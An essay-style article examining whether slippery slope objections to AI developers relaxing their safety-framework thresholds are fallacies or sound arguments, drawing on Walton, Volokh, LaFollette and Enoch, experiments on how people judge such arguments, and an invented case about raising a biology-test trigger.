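# Slippery slope arguments in decisions to relax AI safety thresholds

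## What a slippery slope argument is and what relaxing a threshold means

A slippery slope argument is an argument against a first step that is acceptable, or nearly so, in itself, on the ground that it makes a much worse later outcome more likely. For example, opponents of gun registration warn that it could lead to confiscation, and opponents of voluntary identity cards warn that the cards could become compulsory. The argument now also comes up in disputes about AI safety thresholds. Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI systems have published these thresholds, which are stated levels of capability, test result or risk at which the company must add safeguards, delay a model or stop work on it. When a company revises its thresholds, critics often object that one relaxation will lead to others until the commitment is empty, and defenders often reply that this objection is the slippery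 slope fallacy.

Judging that exchange calls for some care with definitions, because people use "slippery slope" for several different arguments and a company can weaken a threshold without changing the number in it.

### The parts of the argument

In 1910 the logician Alfred Sidgwick described what he called the "thin edge of the wedge" objection: once we begin a certain course, consistency gives us no reason to stop at one place rather than another, and we end up somewhere plainly wrong. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, follows the idea from there into the logic textbooks, whose authors mostly filed it under informal fallacies. One of them, Beardsley, nevertheless granted that some slippery slopes are good arguments. Walton's complaint is that writers on the subject never agreed on what they were classifying. Still, the definitions he compares have a common core:

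1. Someone proposes a first step that looks acceptable.
2. Taking that step sets off a process that makes some later step more likely.
3. The later step, or the last in a chain of them, would be very bad.
4. Therefore the proposer should not take the first step.

The process in the second line is the slope mechanism. The argument depends mostly on it, but people often leave it out. In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, to prevent certain inherited diseases. Opponents called it "the first step on the road to designer babies". *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton regards this exchange as a stalemate. The opponents had named only the first and last steps, so the reply was good enough until they supplied the ones in between.

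A slippery slope argument also differs from an ordinary argument from bad consequences because the harm it predicts depends on a further decision. Walton illustrates this with a pair of examples from the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford. Opposing legal cannabis because smoking it causes lung disease is an ordinary argument, since the harm follows from the first step itself. It is a slippery slope argument to say that attitudes to harder drugs will then soften and legislators may one day legalise heroin. Likewise, the claim that relaxing an AI threshold will let a dangerous model out is an ordinary prediction of harm, which tests can support or undermine, while the claim that it will make the next change easier is about how people in a company will decide later.

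Walton requires a strong link between the first decision and the second, including a stretch of the slope on which the person sliding loses the power to stop. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, requires only that the first decision end up "materially increasing the probability" that others will make the second. Volokh's version fits company policy better, because a board that can rewrite a rule twice a year never strictly loses the power to stop, and the argument depends on how likely the board is to use that power. But Volokh writes about decisions that other people will make and sets aside the person who fears his own later change of mind. In an AI company, the same executives may well make both decisions.

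Two of the three main kinds of slope mechanism are causal and precedent-based. In a causal slope, each step physically or socially causes the next. For example, a person who tries heroin develops a tolerance, needs more, and finds stopping harder with every dose. In a precedent-based slope, the reason for the first decision applies equally well to later cases. When the US Supreme Court ruled on flag burning in 1989, Justice Brennan asked whether a government that could ban burning the national flag could also ban burning state flags, copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He saw no defensible place to stop.

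The vague-boundary version, which philosophers call *sorites* after the Greek for heap, starts with a heap of sand that is still a heap after one grain is removed. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Walton points out that this alone is only a puzzle about a word, because nobody is warning against an action. It becomes a slippery slope argument when someone has to act on a vague term and no particular step looks like the one to refuse.

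### What a safety framework does

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links thresholds to safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as usage filters, monitoring or protection against theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, eight state conditions under which the company would halt development, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

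OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the parts connect. The company first identifies a way a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then describes in words the capability that would make this possible. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 would.

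Nobody can measure such a capability directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies and sets in advance the scores, or "indicative thresholds", at which a model may have reached it. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts or in a laboratory. Once a model has crossed the High threshold in biology, it needs security controls, and it also needs protection against misuse before any outside release. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions.

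A company therefore sets two thresholds. The first is the capability it worries about, described in words, and the second is the test score that stands in for it. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the first kind "critical capability levels" and the second "alert thresholds", which a model should reach some way before the critical level. A company that changes the score may be correcting a bad proxy while leaving the described capability the same. It may also be changing which capability it treats as dangerous without admitting it, and the two changes can look identical to outsiders.

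In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had performed well enough in early tests that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the level above High. It had not yet reached a final finding, but it paused the work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

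Between those two dates OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a tightening. One would expect this timing for any revision, strict or lax, because a threshold places little burden on a developer until a model comes near it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

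Developers routinely revise their frameworks. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and in May OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. But the Californian law refers to the thresholds that the developer itself uses, so companies still set their own.

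### Five ways to relax a threshold

A relaxation is any change that makes a threshold harder to trigger or reduces the consequences when a model triggers it. There are at least five ways to relax a threshold, and only one of them changes its numerical value.

One way to relax a threshold is to raise the level that triggers an alert. Google DeepMind has said in writing that it may update its alert threshold if a model sets off an alert but the company judges the risks acceptable and the model's capabilities still distant from the critical level.

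A developer can relax a threshold without changing the trigger by weakening the test. OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), because a determined attacker might achieve the same performance. Dropping any of these conditions would probably lower the same model's score. Testing less often is another way to relax a threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company moved in 2024 from a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to one after every six, after finding that the faster schedule crowded out more thorough work.

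Lowering the safeguard leaves the trigger and the test unchanged, but crossing the threshold then requires less protection. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for one of its thresholds so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risks in question.

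Developers can also relax a threshold through an exception. Some frameworks contain an escape clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards under stated conditions, usually when competitors lack similar ones. The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. OpenAI's clause applies only if the company can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Even then, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Removing any of these conditions would widen the exception. Google DeepMind lists the capabilities and mitigations of other public models among the factors it considers in accepting a risk, but attaches no comparable conditions in that passage.

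Finally, a developer can turn a commitment into a goal. A promise not to release a model until a safeguard is in place becomes an aim to have the safeguard in place by a certain date. The safeguard may be as ambitious as before, or more so, but the consequence of missing it is gone. Anthropic describes the targets in its current safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", on which it will grade itself openly.

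Anthropic gave reasons for its changes, and some may be good. Calling a change a relaxation means that it makes a threshold less strict, and leaves open whether it was a mistake. Erosion is a stronger criticism. It means a series of relaxations that leaves a commitment with little effect on decisions, and that people would have rejected if someone had proposed it all at once.

### The biology test: an invented case

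Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a certain biology test. Models that the developer considers harmless now score that high, so it proposes raising the trigger to 70%. Some staff object that the next request will be for 90%.

The developer must first show that models scoring between 50% and 70% are harmless, using evidence other than the disputed test. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help would be relevant. How common such models are has no bearing on this, because a common model can be dangerous. If the evidence holds up, 50% was a poor proxy for the threshold described in words, and changing the number does not change that threshold.

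The developer should also explain why the new threshold is 70%, based on what models can do at that score. If the developer chose 70% only because today's models don't reach it, the same reasoning will lead to 90% as soon as better models arrive, proving the colleagues' point.

The colleagues have to show that a trigger of 90% would be seriously bad, presumably because some models below it could give a novice real help with a weapon. They also have to show that the first step makes that outcome more likely, which is harder. The step's added probability is the probability of the bad outcome if the company takes the step, minus the probability if it does not. Predicting that someone will ask for 90% isn't enough, because models keep improving and the request might come, and succeed, whatever the company decides today. Refusing the first step can also carry risks. Volokh notes that it may provoke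 a backlash that brings on the outcome its opponents fear, and a trigger that goes off for every harmless model could lead staff to stop taking the test seriously.

The colleagues need a mechanism to make the added probability believable, and they could use any of the three kinds. The team that builds the extra safeguards might lose its budget once fewer models need them, which would make the safeguards harder to restore. The sentence "harmless models now pass" might serve as a precedent. Or there may be no score at which help with biology clearly becomes help with a weapon, so 71% will look no different from 70%. The colleagues must also explain why the company could not establish a stopping point, a line below the first step that it can state, defend and enforce.

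Some of the colleagues may think that 70% is already unsafe. Those who do should say so, because that is an ordinary argument from consequences and the developer can answer it with evidence about models in that range. Volokh observes that people who dislike the first step often make a slippery slope argument anyway, since their listeners may like the first step and fear only the last. Keeping the trigger at 50% would also protect less than it seems to if the company could still test less thoroughly, reduce the safeguards, widen an exception or reword the requirement as an aim.

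## The case that the argument is a fallacy or best avoided

The developer in the biology-test case can reply to colleagues who fear that a trigger of 70% will lead to one of 90% that they are committing a fallacy. Most critical thinking textbooks list slippery slope arguments as fallacies, according to *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008). A fallacy in this sense is an argument that seems convincing but shouldn't be.

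Logicians have disagreed about what the mistake is. Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments*, found competing diagnoses in applied logic textbooks. She also distinguished four types of argument that go by the name and concluded that two of them need not involve any logical error. So a developer who replies "slippery slope fallacy" has not yet told the colleagues what they got wrong. The reply could refer to several objections, some of which are stronger than others in the biology-test case.

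### Steps without reasons

Critics most often object that people assert the links between the first step and the last without giving any reason to believe them. Even Volokh, who takes many slippery slope arguments seriously, wrote with a co-author that "without more details this is hardly an argument at all". Corner opens his chapter on the subject with that line.

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette has made the fullest case for avoiding these arguments. In *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005), he imagines devoted parents who want one dinner out without the children. Someone warns them that a dinner will lead to bigger indulgences, until they mortgage the children's education to pay for a cruise around the world. Nobody would take this seriously. But a counsellor who tells an alcoholic, two years sober, not to have a single drink at an office party is giving the same kind of warning, and it is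 good advice, because she knows how his earlier attempts to drink "just once" ended. The difference is evidence, and most people who warn of slopes don't offer any.

A slippery slope argument needs evidence that the first step would lead to the last, however terrible the last step is. This matters for AI, where the last step is often a catastrophe and people may feel that any risk of it is enough to settle the question. LaFollette's counterexample is a pair of warnings, that nuclear power could lead to a meltdown and that educating the poor could. The feared outcome is the same, but the second warning is laughable because nobody can see how educating the poor would cause a meltdown. If no plausible link is required, any action might lead to disaster.

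He also complains that people tend to drop the word "probably" from the argument. People who think a step is acceptable in itself, and only likely to lead somewhere bad, should regret having to refuse it, but in practice they often condemn it as if it were wrong in itself.

This charge applies to the colleagues' original argument because they named no mechanism, and the harm from a biological weapon, however great, does not explain why one relaxation would lead to another. If they think the chance of a slide is one in five, they should say so and admit that they are giving up a better-calibrated test to avoid it. But they can repair the argument. If they can show that the safeguards team lost staff the last time a trigger moved, they have given a reason that the developer has to address.

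### A line can be drawn anywhere

Another objection is that accepting one step doesn't logically commit anyone to the next, because people can draw a distinction at any point. If trials show that models scoring below 70% give novices no useful help but models scoring 85% do, the developer can accept a trigger of 70% and refuse one of 90% without contradicting itself.

That is a good answer to what LaFollette calls a consistency argument, the claim that the reason for the first step would equally justify a later, worse one. He doesn't count this as a slippery slope argument, though others do. A relevant difference between the two cases rebuts it, and the novice trials would provide one. But if the developer chose 70% only because today's models fall below it, there is no such difference, and the colleagues can call the reason bad without predicting anyone's behaviour.

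The charge of fallacy doesn't apply to a prediction about behaviour. Like Volokh, Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, require only that one decision make the next more likely, not that it logically entail it. LaFollette concedes that people may slide from one case to a similar one even when the logic gives them no excuse. Everyone in the meeting may know that 90% is different from 70%, but we can't infer much from that about what they will do in eighteen months, when a finished model with a score of 74% is waiting for release.

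### An objection to every change

Almost any change could be the first of a series, so the slippery slope argument seems to count against every change. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, writing about euthanasia in 1958, called it "the trump card of the traditionalist". He thought it could be used against any reform, and that the better the case for a reform, the more likely its opponents were to use it, because they had no other arguments left.

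LaFollette, who quotes Williams, gives historical examples of slippery slope arguments against social reform. In a published debate of 1846, an American preacher opposed freeing slaves because black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. In 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that the same reasoning led to rights for animals. Opponents of public education and the forty-hour week also used slippery slope arguments. LaFollette grants that such people were often right about the mechanism, since small changes sometimes did lead to large ones. But they were wrong to think the changes were for the worse, because they judged the last step by the morality of their own day, which was the thing in dispute.

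This part of the objection does little to weaken the colleagues' argument. They and the developer agree that it would be bad if a model that could help a novice make a weapon fell below the safety threshold, and people are unlikely to later see that outcome as moral progress.

A more serious objection is that the argument proves too much. The colleagues could use the same words to oppose a move from 50% to 51%. Someone could also reverse the numbers to oppose tightening, arguing that if the company lowers the trigger to 40%, someone will ask for 30%, until the company restricts every model with a basic knowledge of biology. An argument that works equally well in both directions gives no guidance until someone explains why a slide in one direction is more likely. The colleagues may have an explanation, since delays cost money and a looser trigger means fewer of them. But they still have to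 give that explanation and show that this pressure is stronger at their company than the pressure to be careful.

Another objection is that the argument plays on fear and favours whatever rule is already in place. LaFollette thinks it makes people afraid of change itself, when every choice, including doing nothing, shapes what they will do later. Skipping piano practice today makes skipping it tomorrow a little more likely. Similarly, a company that keeps a badly placed trigger may get used to granting exceptions to it, which is also a slippery slope. The 50% figure has no special authority, since somebody chose it, perhaps with much weaker models in mind.

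I would not push this as far as LaFollette does, though, because a safety threshold is an unusual kind of status quo. A company sets one in advance so that it will be awkward to change when a valuable model comes close to it, so some bias towards keeping the existing rule is intended. This does not make the rule right, but it makes "you are just defending the status quo" a weaker objection here than it was in 1846.

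### If there is evidence, why mention a slope?

LaFollette accepts that some slippery slope arguments are cogent but thinks people should avoid them anyway. His best reason is that talking about a slope adds nothing, whether or not the speaker has evidence of what a step leads to. If a legislature proposed a speed limit of 90 miles per hour, nobody would oppose it by talking about slopes, because there is good data on what happened to road deaths when earlier limits went up. People with evidence like this will simply present it, so someone who talks about a slope instead probably has none and is relying on the listener's fears.

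This is good advice for the colleagues. "The last time we moved a trigger, the safeguards team lost half its people" is better than "this is a slippery slope", and easier to check. But the dilemma does not eliminate the slippery slope argument, because colleagues who present their evidence are still making that argument, whether or not anyone uses the phrase.

LaFollette avoids this result partly by definition. He says a true slippery slope argument must run through a series of small, analogous steps, and he tends to reclassify plausible cases. For example, he calls the fear that a small victory will embolden a political opponent to seek a larger one "far from crazy", but classes it as a generalisation from experience. Hinton (2020) also wants a tighter definition, and in *Slippery Slopes Revisited* criticises Walton and others for failing to separate slippery slopes from other arguments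 about consequences. But reclassifying the good examples doesn't show that the reasoning in them was bad.

### Enoch's slope against slopes

The cleverest attack uses the argument against itself. Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, starts from the observation that these arguments depend on a human weakness. People are less than perfect at making distinctions and at acting on them. If the colleagues could trust the company to keep 70% apart from 90%, they would have nothing to warn about. From there the reasoning goes as follows:

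1. People keep to some distinctions well and to others badly.
2. A slippery slope argument is good when it concerns a distinction that people keep badly, and bad when it concerns one that they keep well.
3. To use only the good arguments, people must therefore tell the two kinds of distinction apart.
4. This is itself a distinction, and people are less than perfect at it too.
5. So people who begin with good slippery slope arguments will end up using bad ones, and they ought not to begin.

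Defenders of slippery slope arguments can't easily deny that people are bad at keeping to distinctions, because their own warnings rely on it. But admitting it seems to commit them to Enoch's conclusion.

Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn, psychologists who study how people judge arguments, replied in 2007 that Enoch's case for a ban on slippery slope arguments fails on conceptual and empirical grounds. I think they are right about the ban, though more of Enoch's argument survives than they might like.

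The fourth step is the conceptual weak point, because people can be imperfect at drawing distinctions in general without being very bad at drawing this one. Any slippery slope argument, including Enoch's, needs evidence that the particular slope is slippery. He can answer that he is only borrowing his opponents' method, but that reply works only against those who accept such arguments without asking for evidence. The fifth step also requires weighing the bad uses that would be prevented by giving up the whole form of argument against the good uses that would be lost, and which matters more will vary. Wrongly keeping the biology trigger at 50% might cause the developer some delays and unnecessary safeguards, but ignoring a real slide might do much more harm.

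Corner tested whether people can tell strong slippery slope arguments from weak ones. He asked 80 students at Cardiff University how much they favoured voluntary identity cards, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after reading an argument that the cards would become compulsory. Half read a strong version, in which the government's legal adviser expected a compulsory scheme to be hard to oppose because the House of Lords supported it, and anyone without a card would face a £1,000 fine. The other half read a weak version, in which the Lords opposed the idea and people would have 28 days to show their card at a police station. Support fell by 1.25 points after the strong version and by 0.25 after the weak one, a statistically significant difference, so the students were responding to more than the argument's form.

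This is only a modest reassurance. The strong version described an outcome that was both likelier and worse, so the experiment can't separate the effect of likelihood from that of severity. More importantly, Corner told his students how likely the slide was, which is what people disagree about in a real dispute over a threshold.

Another experiment gives Enoch some support. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, showed 500 Americans statements such as "If Dan spends that extra $5 today, he'll soon be completely broke". Some participants saw a version with a middle step in which Dan spends an extra $20 tomorrow. They rated it as distinctly more logical, although they had no evidence that Dan would do this. They may have been giving fair credit for the sketch of a mechanism, but such a sketch is easy to produce, and each further uncertain step ought to make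 the whole chain less probable.

Enoch has not shown that the colleagues should keep quiet. His charge has force if they can offer only a feeling for how slippery their company is, because people have little reason to trust that sort of judgement in themselves. It loses most of its force once they produce records that others can examine.

### Who finds the argument persuasive

Critics can also argue that if some people accept slippery slope arguments because of their temperament or politics, the arguments may succeed for reasons other than their merits.

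Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch ran 15 studies on political ideology and slippery slope arguments, mostly online surveys in the United States, with further samples of about 200 people each in the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Participants typically reported their own politics and rated how logical they found six short arguments, chosen to avoid political topics. In one, a single cookie leads to ten cookies and then to fifteen pounds of regained weight. More conservative participants gave higher ratings in every country. Across the pooled surveys, a person one standard deviation more conservative rated the arguments about a quarter of a standard deviation higher (standardised coefficient 0.24). The effect is small and leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. Holding extreme views on either side made no reliable difference.

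The researchers then looked for the same pattern in ordinary writing. They collected about 57,000 comments from four political communities on Reddit and had ChatGPT score each one from 0 to 2 for slippery slope thinking. Comments averaged 0.47 in the conservative communities and 0.40 in the liberal ones, a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation. I would put little weight on this difference, because when two of the researchers scored 391 of the comments themselves, they matched ChatGPT on 67.5%, and agreement beyond chance was just 0.34, where 1 is perfect.

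Reliance on intuition seems to be part of the explanation. In an experiment with 501 people, researchers told half of them to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. Those told to think carefully gave an average rating of 4.00 on a nine-point scale, against 4.49 for the others. The drop was larger among conservatives, although the difference between the two political groups was not statistically significant.

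Acceptance of slippery slope arguments is also linked to traits other than politics. In 2021 Adelman and colleagues measured the general tendency to think this way with a six-item scale that included statements like "Small concessions often go from bad to worse". People who scored high tended to trust others less, feel less in control and believe more in conspiracies. *Slippery slope thinking links religiosity to punishment* (Anderson, Ruisch and Kouchaki, 2026) found that more religious people accepted slippery slope arguments more in eight samples from the United States, India and Türkiye. In its pilot study of 392 Americans, the coefficient for religiosity was 0.26 and barely changed after controlling for politics.

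These studies don't show whether a particular slippery slope argument is good. They compare groups of people with one another, and there is no correct score to compare them with. If conservatives find the cookie argument more logical than liberals do, at least one group is misjudging it, but the difference alone doesn't show which. The effect of careful thinking suggests that first reactions are too generous, at least for arguments like these, many of which came from logic textbooks and philosophy websites. It doesn't follow that people are too generous towards a well-supported argument about what a company will do next year. People who tend to accept or reject slippery slope arguments will do so whether the arguments are good or bad.

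Bias can also lead people to dismiss slippery slope warnings. LaFollette observes that people who already want to take the first step are rarely moved by warnings about where it leads. An executive with a model to release is in that position, and may find it convenient to call such warnings fallacies. The research justifies some suspicion of one's own first reaction, and some reluctance to assume that a persuasive warning is well founded.

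Listeners also draw conclusions about the person giving the warning. In *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016) showed 23 people 24 slippery slope arguments and asked what each revealed about the speaker's attitude to the first step. For 76.8% of the arguments, participants said the speaker opposed that step. In a second study, 45 psychology students put the probability of the bad outcome at 0.18 in general and at 0.25 if the first step went ahead. They answered both questions with the argument in front of them, so the difference is not a clean measure of persuasion. Participants still thought the outcome unlikely, though they clearly recognised the speaker's opposition.

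Some of the colleagues may think 70% is the right trigger and worry only about what comes after it, but their managers will probably likewise hear an objection to 70% and answer that. Haigh and colleagues also found that slippery slope arguments seem weaker when the speaker is known to support the first step. A colleague who helped design the new trigger and still warns about 90% may therefore persuade fewer people than a known opponent would, even though the evidence about the safeguards team's budget is the same whoever presents it.

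## The case that the argument can be sound

Slippery slope arguments are often faulty, but Walton agrees with Govier that they don't have to be. The colleagues in the biology-test case need to know what a good version of their warning would contain, and how adopting a 70% trigger could make a 90% trigger more likely.

### Walton's scheme

Walton treats slippery slope arguments as defeasible, meaning that they hold unless someone answers them well enough. Most practical reasoning works this way. For example, a pill's listed side effects are a reason not to take it, until a doctor explains that the effects are rare and the illness is worse.

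A good slippery slope argument therefore shifts the burden of proof. The proposal to raise the trigger stands until the colleagues object to it. If they support their objection properly, the developer has to answer it or give up the proposal, and if the answer is good, the proposal stands again.Walton's 2015 scheme lists the premises that a properly supported objection needs:

1. An agent is considering a first action.
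2. That action would lead to another, and so on through a sequence to a last one.
3. The sequence contains a grey zone, whose beginning and end nobody can locate exactly.
4. The agent can stop at will until some unknown point inside the grey zone.
5. Past that point the agent loses control and has to keep going.
6. The last action is a catastrophe that the agent should avoid if possible.

The conclusion is that the agent should not take the first action. Walton adds a driver, meaning anything that pushes the agent from one action to the next, such as a precedent, public acceptance or a vague word.

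His model case is a father trying to persuade his daughter Alice not to try heroin. Pleasure would drive her to keep using it at first, and withdrawal would later. Alice might reply that she will stop before she reaches the grey zone. But people vary in how quickly they become addicted, so she can't tell where hers begins. For a while she will be right to think that she can stop, and she will have no sign of when she no longer can.

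The fifth premise applies only loosely to a company, since its board keeps the power to stop. It becomes believable if saying no gets harder at each step. For instance, customers may have built products on models that the company would have to withdraw under a stricter trigger, and by the third revision nobody at the company may be willing to accept the consequences of a reversal.

Among the critical questions Walton attaches to his scheme to help a listener find gaps in the argument, one of the most important is whether someone can draw a bright line inside the grey zone and stop there. Novice trials that show where real help begins would supply such a line. Walton also lets the developer argue that a line could be found even if nobody yet knows where it is, because courts often arrive at workable lines by testing a rule against new cases. This argument is less convincing from a company,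 because a court is independent of the people who want the line moved, while a company that promises to find a line later is asking the colleagues to trust the judgement they doubt.

*Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton* (van der Burg, 1993) also summarises six ways to counter a slippery slope argument from Walton's 1992 book. The developer could attack the earliest or weakest link, perhaps by showing that a trigger of 90% would need an outside body's approval. It could say that the future is too uncertain to support the prediction. It could change its goal so that the bad consequence disappears, or reach the same goal by other means, such as replacing the biology test with a harder one that harmless models fail. It could also argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, or that refusing would be worse. These last two replies accept that the slope may be real, so a sound slippery slope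 argument can still be outweighed.

### Van der Burg's criticism

Van der Burg admires the detail in Walton's book but thinks its definition is too wide. One of Walton's cases is a plan to dump a factory's contaminated waste into a stream. The waste would reach a river, build up in the fish and poison the drinking water. Only one person makes a decision in this case, so van der Burg calls it an ordinary warning about long-term effects. In his view, a slippery slope needs a series of similar actions by the same person or institution. Walton's 2015 scheme partly meets this objection because one agent performs all the actions.

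One fear is that if a company relaxes its thresholds, its rivals will relax theirs in response. Van der Burg would call this a spiral of action and reaction, which falls outside his definition of a slippery slope argument. Anyone weighing the decision should take it just as seriously.

He also points out that people can use the argument on themselves. Someone who gets up at 7.40 instead of 7.30 can warn himself that he may start getting up later and later. A company that sets a threshold today to restrain its own decisions next year is in much the same position.

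His more serious criticism is that Walton's approach sets out the premises neatly but doesn't explain why anyone should accept the steps. An argument based on similarity depends on whether the cases are alike and whether a reasonable and effective line separates them, while one based on prediction depends on how probable the sequence is.

For the argument to be sound, the first step must also help cause the later one. Van der Burg imagines someone warning that respect for patients' informed consent will lead to acceptance of infanticide. Even if both happened, a growing respect for personal autonomy might have caused both, and blocking informed consent would then not prevent the acceptance of infanticide. Similarly, commercial pressure might cause the requests for both 70% and 90%, and the added probability would then be zero. Volokh wanted to include case studies of legal slopes in his article,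 but gave up because it is generally so hard to tell whether one law caused the next.

Vague wording and Volokh's mechanisms give the colleagues several ways in which the decision on 70% might itself change something.

### "Significantly help"

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that would "significantly help" a novice make a biological weapon. In a trial, 2 novices in 100 can complete some dangerous procedure with ordinary tools, and each new model raises that number by one. Nobody would call one extra success in 100 significant, so a reviewer who compares each model with the one before will never require the extra safeguards. After twenty models, 22 novices in 100 succeed, eleven times as many as at the start, even though no single review contained an obvious mistake.

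Part of the trouble is what the reviewer compares the new model with. If it is always the original tools, everyone can see the small increases add up. OpenAI's threshold for biology keeps the total visible by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Under an exception based on marginal risk, the baseline moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, which hides the total.

Even with a fixed baseline, it is unclear where "significantly" begins. Five extra successes in 100 might be significant, or eight, or twelve. The reviewer can't just stop at the edge of the unclear cases, because that edge is unclear too. Van der Burg credits Walton with seeing that this is why vague words lead so easily to slippery slopes.

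The sensible response is to pick a number. Suppose the company picks 10 successes in 100. Someone will object that 10 is hardly different from 11. That is true, and it means that a line that is wrong by one or two does hardly any harm. Without a line, the company could drift all the way to 22. Van der Burg says that any arbitrary line in the grey area will do. A line at 60 would be wrong because it falls outside that area.

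Now suppose that a model scores 11, and the team that built it asks to move the line from 10 to 12, arguing that 10 was arbitrary. Better evidence about what these models can do would be a reason to move the line, but the fact that 10 was arbitrary is not, because 12 is just as arbitrary.

Drawing such a line is easier than keeping it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Volokh quotes, distinguished between lines that people can reasonably defend and lines that they can effectively defend. Some lines are reasonable but won't hold in practice. Arbitrary lines seem especially vulnerable. US Supreme Court justices have refused to create exceptions to free speech for profanity and flag burning. Volokh suggests that they may have feared that later judges would accept the principle that the state may punish offensive speech but ignore a limit that looked arbitrary. A company that picks 10 therefore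 needs some way to hold itself to that number.

### How one decision makes the next more likely

Volokh thinks people doubt slippery slopes partly because they imagine well-informed voters with unlimited time and fixed, orderly preferences. A policy those voters oppose today would still be unpopular with them after a first step towards it. His mechanisms are ways real people differ from those voters. He writes about legislatures and courts, and says only that much of the analysis may also apply to executive decisions. The AI threshold counterparts to his mechanisms are therefore invented.

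Sometimes the first step makes the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a town considering a modest plan to put cameras on its street lamps and reuse the tapes every day. A bolder plan would keep the tapes and add face recognition. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want only the modest plan and 60% want the bold one, but 30% of each camera-supporting group think cameras cost too much. The bold plan would get only 42% of the vote. The modest plan would get 56%, because people who want the bold plan prefer some cameras to none. Once the town has bought the cameras, their cost is no longer an objection, and the bold plan passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only the modest plan have helped bring about the bold one, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

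An AI developer might likewise build a version of a model with weaker filters for a few vetted laboratories. Most of the expense is in the engineering, contracts and monitoring. Offering the same version to every paying customer would then cost little extra, and managers who had opposed a wider release as too much trouble would no longer have a reason to object.

In his leading example, Volokh lists six ways gun registration could lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier. The police could use the register to find out whose houses to search, and it may also give them legal grounds for a warrant.

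A decision can also change people's attitudes. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government did not need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of emails and websites in 2001, most people on both sides accepted that ruling as correct and argued about whether the internet was like the telephone. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. People who lack the time to study a question treat a rule's existence as evidence that it is right, which is often reasonable. For example, someone who knows nothing about peyote may suppose that Congress consulted experts before banning it.

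However, people tend to forget the details. The 1979 ruling relied partly on callers knowing that the phone company kept records, since their bills listed their long-distance calls. This argument did not apply to the internet, and by 2001 it was no longer part of the debate.

Volokh expects attitudes to shift most when a subject is complex and seems to call for expert judgement, when people trust the institution that made the rule, and when they have no strong views of their own. A biology threshold at an AI company could easily meet all these conditions. New employees who find a 70% trigger in the framework will probably assume that somebody proved it safe, and they may not know that the evidence came from one trial with one kind of model.

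The first step can also make the next one look moderate. In one experiment that Volokh describes, half the people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one picked the mid-priced one. When the choice also included an expensive camera, more than two and a half times as many people picked the mid-priced camera as the cheap one. Similarly, a trigger of 90% looks extreme next to 50% and 70%, but it looks like a compromise if 70% is the current rule and somebody wants to abolish the test.

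People may also misread what happens after the first step. If crime falls after a new gun law, voters may credit the law when a change in the population was the real cause. A company that relaxes a threshold could make a similar mistake after a quiet year. Suppose the change doubled the yearly chance of a serious attack from 5% to 10%. The chance of a year without an attack would fall only from 95% to 90%, so one such year is almost no evidence about whether the change was safe. The managers who approved the change may still count it as a success, and Volokh warns that a policy's backers often have a large part in judging its results.

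People can tolerate a series of small changes without changing their attitudes, because they pay little attention to each one. In the gun example, voters are too busy to worry about registration or any of the minor rules that follow, until the rules add up to something close to confiscation. Similarly, a framework's change log might record a less frequent test, a narrower definition and a longer deadline. An employee who would have resigned over all three at once might not comment on any of them, especially if complaining about one line would seem petty. However, Volokh adds that people sometimes object more to a string of small changes than to one large one.

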